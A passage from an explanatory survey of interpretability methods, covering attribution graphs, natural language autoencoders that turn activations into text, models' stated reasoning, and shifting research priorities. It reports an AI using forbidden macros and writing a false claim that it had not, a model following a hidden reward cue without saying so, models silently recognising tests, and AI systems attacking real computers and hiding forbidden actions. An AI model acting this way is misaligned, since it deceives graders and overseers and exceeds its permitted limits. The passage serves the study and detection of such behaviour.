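However, Friedman and colleagues pointed out that the early graphs took the attention heads' weights as given. They could show which information a head had passed on, but not why it had selected a particular token. A 2025 method added this step. The graphs are also complex objects that trained researchers need to interpret carefully, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). And because the effects are estimates for one prompt, a graph, unlike a proven sufficient reason, doesn't guarantee that the model will do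 the same with another prompt.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to make a model's activations easier to read. The method uses two further copies of the language model. The first turns the activations at one token into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a good description must contain much of the information in the activations.

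The researchers measured success as

1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the second copy relied mainly on the meaning of the texts rather than on a hidden code in the wording.

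In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the text describing its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in this text to fit "mouse" instead. They then reconstructed activations from both versions of the text and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The intervention worked only about half the time, making the model end the line with "mouse" or "house", but it shows that the text described something that could affect the output.

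Explanations of single outputs also helped the researchers find a more general cause without a rule set for the whole model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

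The texts often contained false claims about what the model had just read, though, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, a text about a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific details, and claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. People can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

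Anthropic also tested whether the texts help auditors investigate a model. The company had trained a model to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the texts and in less than 3% without them.

Reading the texts is easier than interpreting an attribution graph, but producing them takes a lot of computation because the system writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it translates. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens, many times more than a person would want to read.

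### The model's stated reasons

The simplest way to explain a language model's output is to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering. This produces an explanation for almost any output, but the explanation is itself an output, and nothing ensures that it describes how the model reached its answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and the model always gave one. When they added a line to the instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. Removing the line reveals its influence, so a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed works better here than the model's own account. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact wording, so this example doesn't show how often models leave out the real reason.

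In a more realistic case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small automated commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The texts for its activations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

Models may also recognise a test without saying so. On a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while programming, translations of the model's internal state showed signs of this recognition in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. The translations are imperfect, and nobody can check these figures against the model's actual internal state. The method can also miss what a model openly writes. On one test, it found fewer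 signs than the model's written reasoning contained, probably because the researchers translated only 50 tokens from each long response.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

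### Whether to aim for a complete account

Lindsey's update, from December 2026, describes a major change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts work together. It now prioritises research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gave was the concern that written reasoning will reveal less, which makes tools that directly inspect a model's activations more urgent. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Anthropic's text method inspects activations directly, but in May the company called it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

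Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Some researchers still seek a complete account. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers thought. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative sides as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also argues that a whole network may be easier to understand than a selected part, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could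 be doing.

thezvi considers this important work but thinks some of the reactions were exaggerated, partly because the 90% figure is not directly comparable with earlier, much lower estimates. If Cammarata is right, rules about internal units could have conditions that people understand, as they did in Towell and Shavlik's DNA networks. The list could still be extremely long. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the conditions are ordinary words, and some features still need many rules.
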